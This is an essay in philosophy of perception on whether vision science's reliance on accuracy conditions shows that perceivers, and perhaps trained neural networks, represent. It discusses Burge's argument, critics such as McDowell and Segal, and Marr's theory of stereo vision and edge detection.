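# Accuracy conditions in vision science and whether they show that perceivers and trained networks represent

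## Constancy, ambiguous input and accuracy conditions

Vision science studies how people and other animals see, and much of it concerns how a creature gets from light falling on the eye to a fairly reliable grasp of the things around it. Researchers routinely call the states of the visual system representations, meaning roughly that these states are about the surroundings and can be accurate or inaccurate. Philosophers disagree over how much this term implies. Tyler Burge and Michael Rescorla argue that the science's explanations depend on representation, so anyone who accepts the science must also accept that perceivers represent. Ganson, Bronner and Kerr, in *Burge's Defense of Perceptual Content*, describe the main rival as a relational view. On that view, seeing a tree is standing in a certain relation to it, and accuracy is no part of what seeing is.

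A similar question arises for artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current image recognition. Neuroscientists use some of these networks as models of the primate visual system, and researchers who study these networks call their internal states representations about as freely as vision scientists do with the states of perceivers.

### The scene and the light at the eye

A distal property is a property of something in the environment, such as a plate's diameter or the fraction of light that a wall reflects. The proximal stimulus is the physical input at the sense organ, which in vision is the pattern of light on the retina. Burge and Burge (2022), in *Shape, Perspective, and What Is and Is Not Perceived*, also count a thing's distance and tilt relative to the viewer as distal, since these are facts about its position and orientation in the environment.

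A round dinner plate lying at a slant casts an elliptical patch of light on the retina, yet the plate looks round. Some trace of the ellipse remains in the experience, and Renaissance painters learned, with some difficulty, to use it. According to Burge and Burge, the consensus in vision science is that people perceive the plate's distal shape and not the retinal image, although the image affects how the plate looks.

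Tyler Burge co-wrote this article, which replies to dissenters. Morales, Bax and Firestone had reported in 2020 that people took longer to pick out an ellipse when the other object was a circle tilted to project the same ellipse, and concluded that vision also represents this "perspectival shape". Burge and Burge answer that matching the two outlines removes the most useful cue and leaves weaker ones such as shading, so slower responses are to be expected. In the first experiment, subjects were also less accurate in the harder condition (94.6 percent against 98.5). The reply shows that the experiments fail to isolate perspectival shape as the cause of the delay, but it does not rule out that people sometimes perceive that shape.

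The gap between stimulus and scene matters because the first does not fix the second. Take a disc 10 cm across and hold it face on, 1 m from one eye. Lines drawn from its opposite edges to the eye meet at an angle of about 5.7 degrees, and this angle determines how large an image the disc casts on the retina. Now replace it with a disc 20 cm across at 2 m. The angle is again about 5.7 degrees. For a disc of diameter *s* at distance *d*, the angle θ satisfies

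tan(θ/2) = *s* / 2*d*

so only the ratio of size to distance makes a difference. A disc 1 m across at 10 m would do as well, and so would one 50 m across at half a kilometre. Suitable ellipses tilted away from the viewer can cast the same outline too. Nobody could work out from the angle alone which of these things was there.

One proximal stimulus could have come from many different scenes, which is called underdetermination. In real viewing, a second eye, head movements and surface texture help, but they add to the proximal stimulus without necessarily removing the ambiguity. Burge makes his claim about retinal stimulation as a whole. In a passage from his book *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he writes that the same firings of retinal sensors are compatible with numerous possible causes, including physically possible ones. Even so, people usually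 see one definite scene and get it more or less right.

### Constancy of size and lightness

When the 10 cm disc moves back from 1 m to 2 m, its angle drops from 5.7 degrees to about 2.9, but in ordinary conditions it looks like the same disc farther away, not like one shrunk to half its size. Cohen, in *Perceptual Constancy*, gives the more extreme case of two telephone poles, one seen from 100 m and the other from 1 m, which look the same size in some ordinary sense. Perceptual constancy is the capacity to perceive a distal property as the same while the proximal stimulus changes, and size constancy is this capacity applied to size. Many stimuli thus go with a single unchanged size, unlike in underdetermination, where one stimulus is compatible with many possible scenes. But a disc that stayed at 1 m and shrank to half its diameter would produce the same drop in angle. Ganson and colleagues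 point out that a perceiver with size constancy therefore needs some way to tell receding from shrinking.

Lightness is how white, grey or black a surface looks. The corresponding distal property is reflectance, the fraction of incoming light that the surface sends back. The eye receives luminance, the amount of light coming off the surface, which for a matt surface is in effect the product of reflectance and illumination. A teaching page from JoVE puts the reflectance of white paper at 90 percent and that of black paper at 10 percent. If 100 units of light fall on the white sheet and 900 on the black one, each sends back 90, so their luminance is the same. Lightness constancy is the capacity to keep seeing the white sheet as white and the black one as black when the lighting changes. The problem of recovering reflectance from luminance is severe. Ganson and colleagues cite work by Wallach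 from 1948 for the finding that any given luminance can look like any shade from white to black in suitable surroundings.

Some aspects of an experience can change even when constancy holds. Cohen's example is an unpainted cup, half in shadow, which looks uniform in colour even though a viewer must respond differently to the two halves to see the edge of the shadow. Cohen also describes an experiment by Arend and Reeves (1986), in which subjects adjusted a patch of colour under one light until it matched a standard patch under another. When told to match hue and saturation, they made settings which suggest, on Cohen's reading, that the patches had initially looked quite different. When the same subjects were told to make the patch look as if it came from the same piece of paper as the standard, their settings suggest that the patches had looked much alike. The subjects could respond in either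 way, and the instructions determined which response the experiment measured. Cohen concludes that nobody yet has a fully general account of which similarities make a case of constancy.

Burge defines constancies as capacities "systematically to represent a given particular or attribute as the same" through large changes in stimulation. This definition assumes that perception represents, so anyone who doubts that will want a different one. In *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, Adams and Maher define a constancy mechanism as a capacity to produce a single type of response to varying input, so that the response correlates with a single type of distal stimulus. Critics of Burge can agree that constancy in this sense exists and still ask what justifies describing it as representation.

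### Accuracy conditions

An accuracy condition is how the world must be for a state to be accurate. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception*, you see a red fish that looks blue to you. Your experience is accurate only if the fish is blue, so your experience is inaccurate.

Having an accuracy condition is therefore different from being accurate. Suppose that someone looking with one eye in a dark room sees one of the discs as 10 cm across and 1 m away. The accuracy condition of this perceptual state is that a disc of that size is at that distance. The state is accurate if the person is looking at the 10 cm disc at 1 m, but a state with the same condition is inaccurate if the person is looking at the 20 cm disc at 2 m. An inaccurate state must still have an accuracy condition, because being inaccurate means failing to meet it.

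Many states have no accuracy condition. In the interview *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez 2014), Burge gives the examples of pains and tickles, which are not in themselves accurate or inaccurate. Adams and Maher describe a man hunting scorpions in the Arizona desert. He swings his net at what looks like a scorpion under a rock, but it is a plastic one that a graduate student planted. He then sits down on another rock and a real scorpion stings him. His visual experience of the plastic scorpion was inaccurate, but his pain is not a mistake about anything. Desires fall in between. A desire for rain is about rain, and rain would satisfy it, but a dry day does not make the desire inaccurate in the way that it makes a belief that it is raining false.

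The fact that experiences sometimes mislead us does not show that they have accuracy conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a car in your neighbour's driveway, which may mislead you into thinking that she is at home. The car is neither accurate nor inaccurate, and the mistake is in your belief. Charles Travis, a philosopher who denies that experiences have accuracy conditions, thinks of perception in a similar way. Suppose you see Sid and Pia touch hands at dinner and wrongly take them to be having an affair. On his view, the mistake is in what you concluded, because your experience just presented you with two people touching hands.

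However, most people intuitively think that someone who looks at the red fish and sees it as blue is *seeing* wrongly, whatever they believe. A viewer who knows about the trick and believes that the fish is red still sees it as blue. This is some evidence that experience itself has accuracy conditions, though an opponent can explain it as an inclination towards a false belief, which the viewer resists. Burge does not think that such reflection can decide the matter, and argues instead from what perceptual psychology must assume in order to explain anything.

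### Content, vehicle and the registration of information

A state's content is what it represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two uses of the word. The contents of a bucket are the things inside it, while the contents of a newspaper are what its stories convey. Perceptual content is content in the second sense, and on the usual view an accuracy condition specifies it. The vehicle is the physical state that carries the content. A printed newspaper story's vehicle is ink on paper, though the same story can also appear on a screen. A perception's vehicle is presumably some pattern of activity in the brain.

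A vehicle need not share the properties that it represents. When someone sees a disc 10 cm across, their brain activity is neither round nor 10 cm wide. A researcher can therefore find the vehicle without knowing its content. For example, a group of cells might fire whenever a disc fills 5.7 degrees of the visual field. The cells would fire equally for the small near disc and the large far one. Their firing would correlate with the angle, and often with the presence of a disc as well. More careful recording would not by itself show which of these, if any, the firing represents.

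Perhaps it represents nothing and only correlates. Adams and Maher illustrate mere correlation with a fossilised Megalosaurus thigh bone. The fossil's size and shape depend on those of the original bone, so the fossil carries information about the bone, but it cannot misrepresent the bone. If a palaeontologist mistakes some of the surrounding rock for part of the fossil and so overestimates the animal's size, she has made the error.

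Burge uses the term "information registration" for states of living things that reliably correlate with some condition, have the function of doing so, and have no accuracy condition that contributes to explanation. Ganson and colleagues report that he counts human smell as an example. Our olfactory system evolved to register chemicals in the air at the nostrils, and Burge finds no constancies in it and no ambiguity about distant causes that it has to overcome.

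A registering state can malfunction, and philosophers such as Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan have tried to explain representational error as biological failure of this kind. Burge objects that error and biological failure are different things. His example, as reported in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is an animal whose predator detector goes off too often. Each false alarm is a misrepresentation, yet the alarms might leave the animal fitter overall if the extra running made it stronger and more agile. The example shows that an inaccurate state can be useful, but it is less clear that it refutes every theory based on function. A defender of such a theory could judge failure by what the detector was selected for and set aside the side benefits of a single alarm.

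For Burge, a creature represents, rather than merely registers, when the best scientific explanation of what it does requires accuracy conditions. Someone could also write down an accuracy condition for a thermostat, such as that its "on" state is accurate if and only if the room is colder than 18 degrees. But we could fully explain why the heating came on by saying that a metal strip bent as it cooled and closed a circuit, and mentioning accuracy would add nothing. Where an explanation doesn't need accuracy conditions, Burge calls the appeal to them "dispensable, redundant, and misleading".

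### What a trained network is

An artificial neural network is a large mathematical function made up of simple parts called units. Each unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the sum, commonly one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the unit's activation. The units are arranged in layers. In a network for recognising images, the brightness values of the pixels feed the first layer, the activations of each layer feed the next, and the last layer gives the output, for instance a probability for each category on a list. The weights usually start out random, so the output is useless at first. To train the network, engineers supply images labelled with the desired answers and choose a loss, a number that is high when the output fits the label badly. One standard loss is minus the natural logarithm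 of the probability that the network assigns to the label. This loss is about 2.3 if the probability is 0.1, and about 0.1 if it is 0.9. The training program works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over many images. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations differ from one image to the next.

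A single photograph is as ambiguous as the view through one eye, and a camera at the right distance from either disc would give the network the same outline. The network's activations correlate with many things in the image and in the photographed scene, and researchers readily say that some of them represent edges, faces or dogs. Do explanations in vision science and in the study of trained networks need the notion of accuracy, or do researchers merely talk in those terms?

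## The argument from explanatory practice to representation

For vision science, Burge's answer is that the explanations do need the notion. The long version of his argument is the book *Origins of Objectivity*. A shorter one is *Origins of Perception* (2010), an essay that grew out of a lecture in Lisbon and now also exists in Portuguese, as Barcellos's *Tradução do original “Origins of Perception”* (2026). Put as a list of premises, the argument runs:

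1. Perceptual psychologists explain how perceivers get from proximal stimuli to states about distal properties.
2. They identify these states by their accuracy conditions.
3. Their explanations succeed.
4. The explanations would fail if someone removed the accuracy conditions.
5. If successful explanations cannot do without something, we should accept that it exists.

So perceivers have states with accuracy conditions; that is, they represent. Rescorla argues similarly from Bayesian models of perception.

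### From stimulus to state

Premise 1 describes a research programme that Burge, in the essay Barcellos translated, traces to Hermann von Helmholtz in the late nineteenth century. Burge thinks it became a mature science in the 1970s, with the arrival of computer simulation. The stimulus alone determines neither the scene nor what the perceiver will see, so Burge takes the psychologist's task to be finding the laws that lead from a registered stimulus to one definite perceptual state. These laws favour some possible causes of the stimulus over others. They also explain illusions, because an unusual cause can produce the same stimulus as a usual one.

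McDowell (2013), in *Tyler Burge on disjunctivism (II)*, notes, for example, that Burge describes the visual system as computing ratios between light intensities along edges. Suppose the white and black papers from the lightness example, with reflectances of 90 and 10 percent, lie side by side under one lamp. If 100 units of light fall on each, they reflect 90 and 10 units. If 900 units fall on each, they reflect 810 and 90. The ratio at the edge is 9 to 1 in both cases, so a visual system that relies on the ratio can stay in the same state. That state is accurate if the first surface reflects nine times as large a share of the light as the second. Now suppose one half of a uniform grey sheet is lit nine times as strongly as the other, with a sharp boundary between them. The ratio at the boundary is also 9 to 1, so a system that used nothing else would go into the same state, but the state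 would be inaccurate. Real visual systems use much more than one ratio, but Burge has this pattern of explanation in mind.

The example also shows what premise 2 means. The perceiver is in the same state under the dim lamp, under the bright lamp and in front of the trick sheet, although the luminances differ and the state is inaccurate in one of the three cases. It is the same state because, in each case, the world would have to be the same way for it to be accurate. Burge assumes that psychologists sort perceptual states at least partly by these accuracy conditions.

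He thinks highly of the results and ranks vision science above many areas of biology. The dispute is mostly about the other premises, especially premise 4. If we drop the accuracy condition and call the state in the example just "state S", we can still say that a ratio of 9 to 1 at an edge causes S, and so correctly predict when S will occur, but we can no longer say that the perceiver is right about the papers and wrong about the sheet.

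An opponent will want to replace accuracy with correlation or biological function. In ordinary surroundings S correlates with a ninefold difference in reflectance, and perhaps it has the biological function of doing so. On this view, the sheet is just a case where the correlation fails. Burge told Muñoz-Suárez that explanations in terms of information and function are "too unspecific" to capture how accurate and inaccurate states form. Against this view he also relies on his distinction between error and biological failure. Purely neural explanations leave out the relation between the brain and the environment, which is what perceptual psychology studies.

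This reply works if the science has to explain how accurate and inaccurate states form, because an explanation that leaves out accuracy can't do that. It has less force against someone who thinks the science only has to explain when S occurs and what it leads the animal to do. Burge can answer that researchers' own questions settle the matter, since researchers ask why people see one grey sheet as two different shades. Frances Egan also accepts the science, but she treats such descriptions as a gloss on the theory rather than part of it.

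Relationalists would remove accuracy conditions differently, by leaving only the perceiver's relation to the thing seen. In the essay that Barcellos translated, Burge objects that there are indefinitely many perceptual ways of picking out any one property, and that psychologists mainly study those ways. His best example is blur. When you take off your glasses, the page looks blurred, but it doesn't seem to have a smudge on it. The blur belongs to how you see the page, and vision scientists study it. I think most relationalists would have to grant this, but they could add that the relation itself can be better or worse, just as you still hear your friend on a bad phone line. Blur shows that there are ways of seeing, but it takes a further step to show that each way has an accuracy condition.

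### The test of triviality

Someone could assign accuracy conditions to many things besides the thermostat. Burge points out that we could treat an organism's DNA as representing, more or less accurately, the body the organism develops, or the state of a planet in its orbit as representing the planet's normal path round the sun. We would learn nothing about growth or orbits by doing so. In *Origins of Objectivity* he calls such accuracy conditions trivial, because invoking them "gains no empirical traction".

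We test whether an accuracy condition is trivial by trying to explain the state without it and checking whether the explanation leaves anything out. In Barcellos's translation, Burge lists what we may use instead: the stimulus at the sense organ, the mathematical operations on signals from different sensors, the statistical correlations between the organism's states and things around it, and the biological functions of these states.

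Fred Dretske made one kind of bacterium famous among philosophers. It contains a chain of tiny magnetic crystals, which turns the cell like a compass needle. In the northern hemisphere, swimming along the earth's magnetic field takes the cell downwards, away from water with too much oxygen for it. In places without stray magnets, this arrangement kept the cell's ancestors alive. If someone holds a strong magnet the wrong way round nearby, the magnet turns the crystals and the cell swims the way it is pointing, up towards the oxygen. One could say that the direction of the crystals is accurate if and only if there is less oxygen that way, and so call the cell's state inaccurate in this case. But once we know what turned the crystals and how the arrangement helped the cell's ancestors survive, calling the state inaccurate tells us nothing more.

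Burge thinks that the same treatment fails for the papers and the grey sheet. He conjectures that the capacities that pass the test are the ones that involve perceptual constancies. He does not attribute the difference to complexity, since he allows that some sensory systems do very elaborate processing without representing anything. Even within vision, not everything passes the test. In *Reply to Block*, Burge (2014) classes the first inputs to a perceptual system, and the very early results of processing them, as mere registration.

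It is less clear what passing the test shows. According to *burge on perception and representation*, a blog post about one of his talks, Burge defines a representational state as one whose formation science cannot explain without accuracy conditions. On that definition, whether bees represent flowers could depend on how good psychologists are at finding other explanations. In the essay he is more careful, and treats the role of accuracy in explanation as a sign of what kind of state it is. He says there that being representational is a real feature of the state, not of somebody's attitude to it. But a sign can mislead, and Burge writes only that accuracy conditions are *apparently* ineliminable. He told Muñoz-Suárez that science is always open in principle to reductions, though he thinks that none of those philosophers have offered comes close to succeeding.

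### Vocabulary, explanation and existence

The claim that vision science is committed to representation could mean that vision scientists use the word "representation", that their explanations need states with accuracy conditions, or that such states must exist if the explanations are true. These claims are easy to confuse.

Premise 4 moves the argument from vocabulary to explanation. Premise 2 cannot do this alone, because researchers might sort states by accuracy conditions out of habit, as people still talk about the sun rising. Burge is clear that using the word "representation" proves nothing. In the essay that Barcellos translated, Burge says that many biologists, psychologists and philosophers use the word so broadly that it covers all registration of information, including a plant's sensitivity to light and a water pump's sensitivity to the water level. He objects to this usage only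 because it adds nothing to the explanations and hides a distinction he cares about.

According to premise 5, representation exists if the explanations that appeal to it succeed, as premise 3 claims they do. Burge accepts this because he thinks science is our best guide to what kinds of things there are. Psychologists find law-like patterns involving representation, so there is empirical reason to think that it is a real kind. The main opponents are instrumentalists, and Burge cites Daniel Dennett. An instrumentalist can agree that we explain and predict behaviour best by treating a creature as if it had accurate and inaccurate states, but deny that anything more is going on. Burge thinks that few people still hold this view and that it conflicts with the usual realist attitude to science.

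However, even realists don't accept everything that a good explanation relies on. Physicists treat a planet as a point with mass but no size, and they would struggle to do celestial mechanics otherwise, but nobody concludes that planets have no size. So premise 5 has to exclude anything that scientists regard as a simplification. Burge could accept this, since vision scientists do not usually introduce accuracy as a convenient fiction. But he would then have to show both that an explanation needs accuracy conditions and that they are not there just to make it manageable.

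Even if perceptual states have accuracy conditions, they may not have them by nature. Burge wants the stronger conclusion, that an accuracy condition is part of what makes a perceptual state the kind of state it is. But an explanation can require a fact about a thing that isn't part of that thing's nature. We cannot explain the tides without the moon's distance from the earth, but the moon would still be the moon if it were farther away. Burge's best support for the stronger conclusion is premise 2, that psychologists use accuracy conditions to say which state a perceiver is in. Springle, in *Perception, Representation, Realism and Function*, calls this a "realist strategy" and argues that it fails to show that perceptual states have accuracy conditions constitutively. She thinks it may support a different kind of representationalism.

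### What researchers mean by the word

If psychologists use "representation" in a sense that fits thermostats, their usage does not support premise 2. *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (Favela and Machery 2023) provides some evidence about this from a survey of when researchers would apply the word. Favela and Machery sent 14,338 emails, many of which university servers blocked, and also advertised online. In all, 736 people completed the survey. After excluding some of them, they analysed the answers of neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers.

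Participants read descriptions of experiments in which part of the brain responds to pictures, mainly of faces. They then rated six statements about the response on a seven-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". In three of the statements, the brain activity represents the stimulus, is about it, or identifies it. In the other three, it responds to the stimulus, processes it, or carries information about it. Participants did not have to define any of these terms.

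In the survey, a very large majority said that cognition involves representations. But when neuroscientists and psychologists were asked whether a particular piece of brain activity represented a face, their average answer was "neither agree nor disagree". Individual answers clustered around that midpoint rather than splitting between strong agreement and strong disagreement. The participants were more willing to say that the brain responds to the face, processes it or carries information about it.

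Favela and Machery also varied the descriptions. The ratings changed little when the response came from a whole brain area rather than a single neuron. Psychologists were more willing to say "represents" when the area responded only to faces than when it also responded to houses, but the effect was small (about 0.3 standard deviations). For neuroscientists it was smaller still and not significant. Telling participants that the area was part of a larger network for recognising faces had no detectable effect on their willingness to say "represents".

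The result that matters most for Burge is how researchers judged a description of a brain area that responds to faces but responds once to a house. Favela and Machery predicted that scientists would call this a misrepresentation, but on average, neuroscientists and psychologists disagreed with that label. Philosophers were less reluctant to use it. If a state cannot misrepresent, it has no accuracy condition in Burge's sense. Favela and Machery suggest that researchers' concept of representation may be too imprecise to separate representations from natural signs such as smoke, which only carry information. If so, the metal strip in a thermostat would count as representing the temperature.

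I don't think this weakens Burge's argument much, because the descriptions were about neurons and brain areas, not about what anybody saw. A stray response to a house could be noise. Nothing in the description implies that the person took the house for a face, and someone who thinks that perceivers misrepresent things could easily refuse to say that one brain area did. Burge holds that neural activity, described on its own, does not show how the brain relates to its surroundings. A better test of premise 2 would be to ask vision scientists whether a person who sees the grey sheet as two different papers sees it wrongly. The sample was also too small for Favela and Machery to separate subdisciplines, so the survey does not show what vision scientists in particular think.

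The survey does count against anyone who argues directly from how often the word "representation" turns up. Baker, in *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, makes a related complaint about the survey's label, "mainstream representationalism". He finds it odd to give an "-ism" to the wide use of a word when it is unclear what theoretical commitments come with it. Favela and Machery stay neutral on whether to reform the concept or get rid of it, but Richmond (2023), in another *Commentary* on the survey, defends it. He thinks it premature to conclude that "representation" has no legitimate role in brain science just because it does not sort neural activity neatly into two classes. Richmond may well be right, but this would not be enough for Burge, since a concept can be useful to scientists without having anything to do with accuracy.

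### The visual system or the perceiver

Even if the premises are all true, the accurate and inaccurate states in the science may belong to the visual system, which would leave open whether the person has any. John McDowell's dispute with Burge raises this possibility, although it began with disjunctivism. On McDowell's version, seeing how things are gives a person a basis for knowledge that an illusion does not, even if she cannot tell the two apart. Burge attacked disjunctivism in 2005, and Goldhaber quotes a later paper in which Burge gives "its incompatibility with science" as its main defect. As Burge reads them, disjunctivists deny that a perception and the corresponding illusion share any state that matters to explanation, whereas psychologists explain both by the same processes.

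McDowell replies that the science and his view are about different things. He says that within what Burge calls the perceptual system, we can isolate a part of the perceiver in which computation explains how states arise. He calls this part a "syntactic engine", Dennett's phrase for something that works by the form of its states and not by what they mean, as a pocket calculator gets sums right without understanding numbers. McDowell adds that computing, in the primary sense, is something human beings learn to do and can only do with comprehension. Visual systems and computers compute in an extended sense, which keeps only part of the word's primary meaning.

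McDowell makes this last point about computing, but someone could say the same about representing. Vision science would then show at most that a part of the perceiver has states that it is illuminating to call representations. McDowell accepts that experiences have content, but he doesn't think a person gets this content by gaining access to the results of computations inside her.

Burge agrees that the processes do not belong to the person. Nobody who looks at the two papers works out the ratio of 9 to 1. But as Coliva (2012) explains in her *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity*, he holds that although the laws of perception operate below the level of the person and out of her control, the states they produce belong to the whole perceiver, even when those states are not conscious. The person sees white paper next to black, and the whole animal uses what it sees to find food or avoid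 a predator. Burge writes that he sees "no sense in which the perceptual system is merely a 'syntactic engine'". He also accuses McDowell of attacking a straw man when McDowell objects to equating an animal's perception with computations inside it.

McDowell answers that his target was Dennett, who did equate them. He also complains that Burge uses "perceptual system" for something that includes both the individual's states and the states of her parts, and so never addresses the parts by themselves. The complaint seems fair as far as it goes. Burge's argument needs a further premise, that the explanations end in states of the perceiver, and calling the whole a perceptual system does not supply that premise.

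The premise is plausible anyway, because the data in vision science usually come from whole people or animals, such as the subjects who adjusted colour patches for Arend and Reeves. Psychologists who run such an experiment want to explain how the patches looked to the subjects, not only what some part of their brains was doing.

This does not refute McDowell's disjunctivism. The person looking at the two papers and the person fooled by the grey sheet could be in the same state with the same accuracy condition, but only the first is in a position to know what is in front of her. McDowell says he never denied such a common factor. *Disjunctivism and Cartesian Idealization* defends him on the grounds that scientists draw a boundary around perceptual processing as a simplifying assumption, to get a clearly defined object of study, and philosophers need not draw the same one. But a philosopher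 who classifies experiences by the knowledge they provide can still accept that perceivers represent.

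## Marr's computational theory and its reference to the environment

Burge's second premise is that psychologists identify perceptual states by their accuracy conditions. Philosophers have mostly tested this claim about scientific practice on the theory of vision that David Marr developed at MIT in the 1970s and set out in his book *Vision* (1982). They disagree about whether the book is evidence for or against the premise.

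### What a system computes and why

Marr thinks we understand an information-processing system only when we understand it at three levels, which he introduces with the example of a cash register. The top level, which he calls the computational theory, covers what the machine computes and why. The register adds prices. It adds rather than multiplies because addition fits the rules of paying for things. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the items should make no difference, paying for them in two piles should cost the same as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price. Marr says these rules define addition.

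The middle level covers how the machine adds, using a representation for the numbers and an algorithm that works on them. Marr uses "representation" to mean a formal system that makes certain information explicit. Thirty-seven is 37 in decimal and 100101 in binary. Decimal numerals make it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten but hard to see whether it is a power of two, and binary numerals do the reverse. A suitable algorithm for decimal numerals is to add the digits from right to left and carry. The bottom level is the hardware. A supermarket till and a child with a pencil can use the same algorithm, although they are physically very different.

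Marr thought that brain scientists had neglected the top level. He compared studying vision through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone, without aerodynamics. In an earlier memo, *Representing Visual Information*, he distinguished only two levels, one for how a system computes and one for what it computes and why.

For vision, the "why" part of a computational theory has to refer to the outside world. Vision works out properties of the scene from images, but many different scenes are consistent with the same images. Marr therefore looks for facts about the physical world that make one solution the right one, and he calls these facts constraints.

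### Matching dots between two eyes

Our eyes see a scene from slightly different positions, so an object's image falls in a slightly different place in each eye. This difference, called disparity, varies with the object's distance. Once the visual system has measured the disparity, it can work out the distance by trigonometry. The hard part is matching each item in the left image with the item in the right image that comes from the same place in the scene. People can do this without first recognising anything. Béla Julesz made pairs of pictures out of random dots. Each picture looks meaningless on its own, but a person who views one with each eye sees shapes at different depths.

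Marr and Poggio (1976), in *Cooperative Computation of Stereo Disparity*, illustrate the problem with a row of four identical dots seen by each eye. Any dot in the left eye's image could match any dot in the right eye's, so there are 16 possible pairs. If every dot has exactly one partner, there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to match them all. Nothing about the dots themselves favors one way over another.

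Marr and Poggio give two facts about surfaces as the reason. First, a point on a surface is in only one place at a time, so a marking in one image should have at most one partner in the other. This uniqueness constraint rules out pairing L1 with both R1 and R2. Second, matter forms cohesive objects, whose surfaces are mostly smooth compared with their distance from the viewer. Disparity should therefore change smoothly across most of the image, which is the continuity constraint.

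To choose among the 24 matchings using continuity, we measure disparity in units of one dot spacing, so that matching L1 with R1 gives a disparity of 0 and matching L1 with R2 gives a disparity of 1.

| Matching | Disparities, from L1 to L4 | Largest jump between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| L1–R1, L2–R2, L3–R3, L4–R4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| L1–R2, L2–R1, L3–R3, L4–R4 | 1, −1, 0, 0 | 2 |
| L1–R4, L2–R3, L3–R2, L4–R1 | 3, 1, −1, −3 | 2 |

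Every matching except the first reverses the order of at least one pair of neighbours, which produces a jump of two steps or more. Continuity therefore selects the first, where the dots are all about equally far away, and this is what people see. The matching in the last row would look like a line of dots receding from the viewer, which Marr says we never see.

The count of 24 assumes that every dot has a partner. If dots may stay unmatched, we could also shift the pairing by one, matching L1 with R2, L2 with R3 and L3 with R4. This gives a constant disparity too, but only three matches instead of four. In *Vision*, Marr shows why such shifts matter less in a detailed scene. Suppose that dots fill 10 percent of the positions at random. At the correct disparity nearly every dot has a partner, so a patch with 1,000 positions contains about 100 matches. At a wrong disparity dots line up only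 by chance, at about 10 percent of 10 percent of the positions, so the patch contains about 10 matches. Marr concludes that if a scene has enough detail, a matching that satisfies the constraints is physically correct.

Marr and Poggio also designed an algorithm, a network with one cell for each candidate pair. Cells on the same line of sight inhibit each other, and neighbouring cells for the same disparity excite each other. The network solved random-dot pictures. Marr later concluded from experiments on human vision that the brain uses a different algorithm, but he kept the computational theory.

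Marr also uses the computational theory to criticise other people's networks. Parvati Dev's network in effect assumed that any line of sight meets only one surface. Marr objects that someone looking into a shallow lake sees both the surface and the bottom. Uniqueness still holds here because each visible marking is either on the surface or on the bottom. Even so, such constraints are generalisations about ordinary scenes. *The Uniqueness Constraint Revisited* derives uniqueness from the fact that most surfaces are opaque, and suggests that the best balance between a constraint's effectiveness and its flexibility may depend on the species and the situation.

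### From brightness to edges

These constraints only make sense for items that belong to a surface. Marr and Poggio point out that when a goldfish swims in a bowl, many points in the image receive light from both the fish and the glass, so they do not correspond to any one place. A sharp change in brightness usually comes from one or the other. Marr's visual system therefore starts by looking for sharp changes, with a filter called the Laplacian of a Gaussian:

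∇²G(*r*) = −(1/πσ⁴) (1 − *r*²/2σ²) e^(−*r*²/2σ²)

Here *r* is the distance from the centre of the filter and σ sets its width. The Gaussian G is a bell-shaped set of weights that blurs the image, removing detail much finer than σ. The Laplacian ∇² then measures how fast the slope of the brightness is changing. Marr chose it because it treats all orientations alike, so the visual system doesn't need a separate filter for each direction.

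The row of brightness values 10, 10, 12, 20, 28, 30, 30 illustrates the idea, leaving out the blurring. The steps from one value to the next are 0, 2, 8, 8, 2, 0, and the changes in these steps are 2, 6, 0, −6, −2. These changes go from positive to negative at the value 20, halfway through the rise in brightness. Marr calls such a point a zero-crossing.

Marr proposes that certain retinal cells apply this filter, and he also shows a silicon chip that applies it. The filter's formula contains nothing about the scene, which is one reason Egan (1992), in *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content*, treats Marr's theory as fundamentally mathematical.

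An edge, in the ordinary sense, is a physical boundary, so Marr says of the zero-crossings that "we have no right to call these edges". He thinks we gain that right from the further fact that scratches, creases, shadows and outlines each have a definite location. So when filters of different widths all produce a zero-crossing in the same place and with the same orientation, it probably has a single physical cause, which may be a change in reflectance, illumination, depth or surface orientation. Marr first lists edges among the things that the visual system describes at this stage, in what he calls the raw primal sketch.

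### Cracks and shadows

In 1986 Burge used Marr's theory to attack individualism, the view that the nature of someone's psychological states does not depend on their surroundings. If individualism is true, two physically identical people are also psychologically identical, wherever they live. Morton writes in *Marr's Theory of Vision and the Argument from Success* that Burge took Marr's constraints to show that the theory classifies psychological states partly by things outside the subject.

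In Burge's example, a woman often sees thin shadows and correctly sees them as shadows. Occasionally an equally thin crack produces exactly the same stimulus, and she misperceives it as a shadow. She has a physical duplicate in a world where people never see shadows of this kind and cracks cause all such stimuli. Burge says that the duplicate sees the cracks as cracks. The two women are in the same physical state when they look at a crack, but only the first misperceives it. If vision science would count their perceptual states as different, it must be identifying the states by what they represent.

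Burge's argument requires that Marr assign content by what normally causes a state in the perceiver's own environment. Marr offers some support for this reading. He writes that our visual processing usually "delivers a true description of what is there", and he explains the stick that looks bent in water as a case that evolution has not equipped us to correct. A theorist who starts from success in normal conditions has a reason to say that the first woman's state represents shadows and the duplicate's represents cracks. However, Marr does not discuss duplicates in different worlds, and had no need to, so Burge has to extend the theory to cover them.

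Gabriel Segal replied in 1989 that we could give both women's states the same, broader content. Both states would represent a "crackdow", his word for a thin dark mark that may be either a crack or a shadow. Neither woman would then be making a mistake, and the duplicates would no longer differ in what they represent. Segal saw no theoretical purpose in assigning two contents when one was enough.

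Segal's argument requires Marr to assign contents no finer than the visual system's ability to tell things apart. Marr's remarks about frogs support this reading, since he denies that a frog detects flies and says that it detects small, moving, black spots of about the right size. His treatment of edges also supports it, because he lists both changes in illumination, such as shadows, and changes in depth, such as cracks, as causes of a single edge. An edge at that stage of processing is therefore quite close to Segal's "crackdow", a category that covers both cracks and shadows.

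But Marr also writes that the purpose of early vision is to sort out which brightness changes come from illumination, which from reflectance and which from the shape of surfaces. He says that, unlike the frog, we "very definitely do compute explicit properties of the real visible surfaces". A later state in the first woman might therefore represent a shadow specifically.

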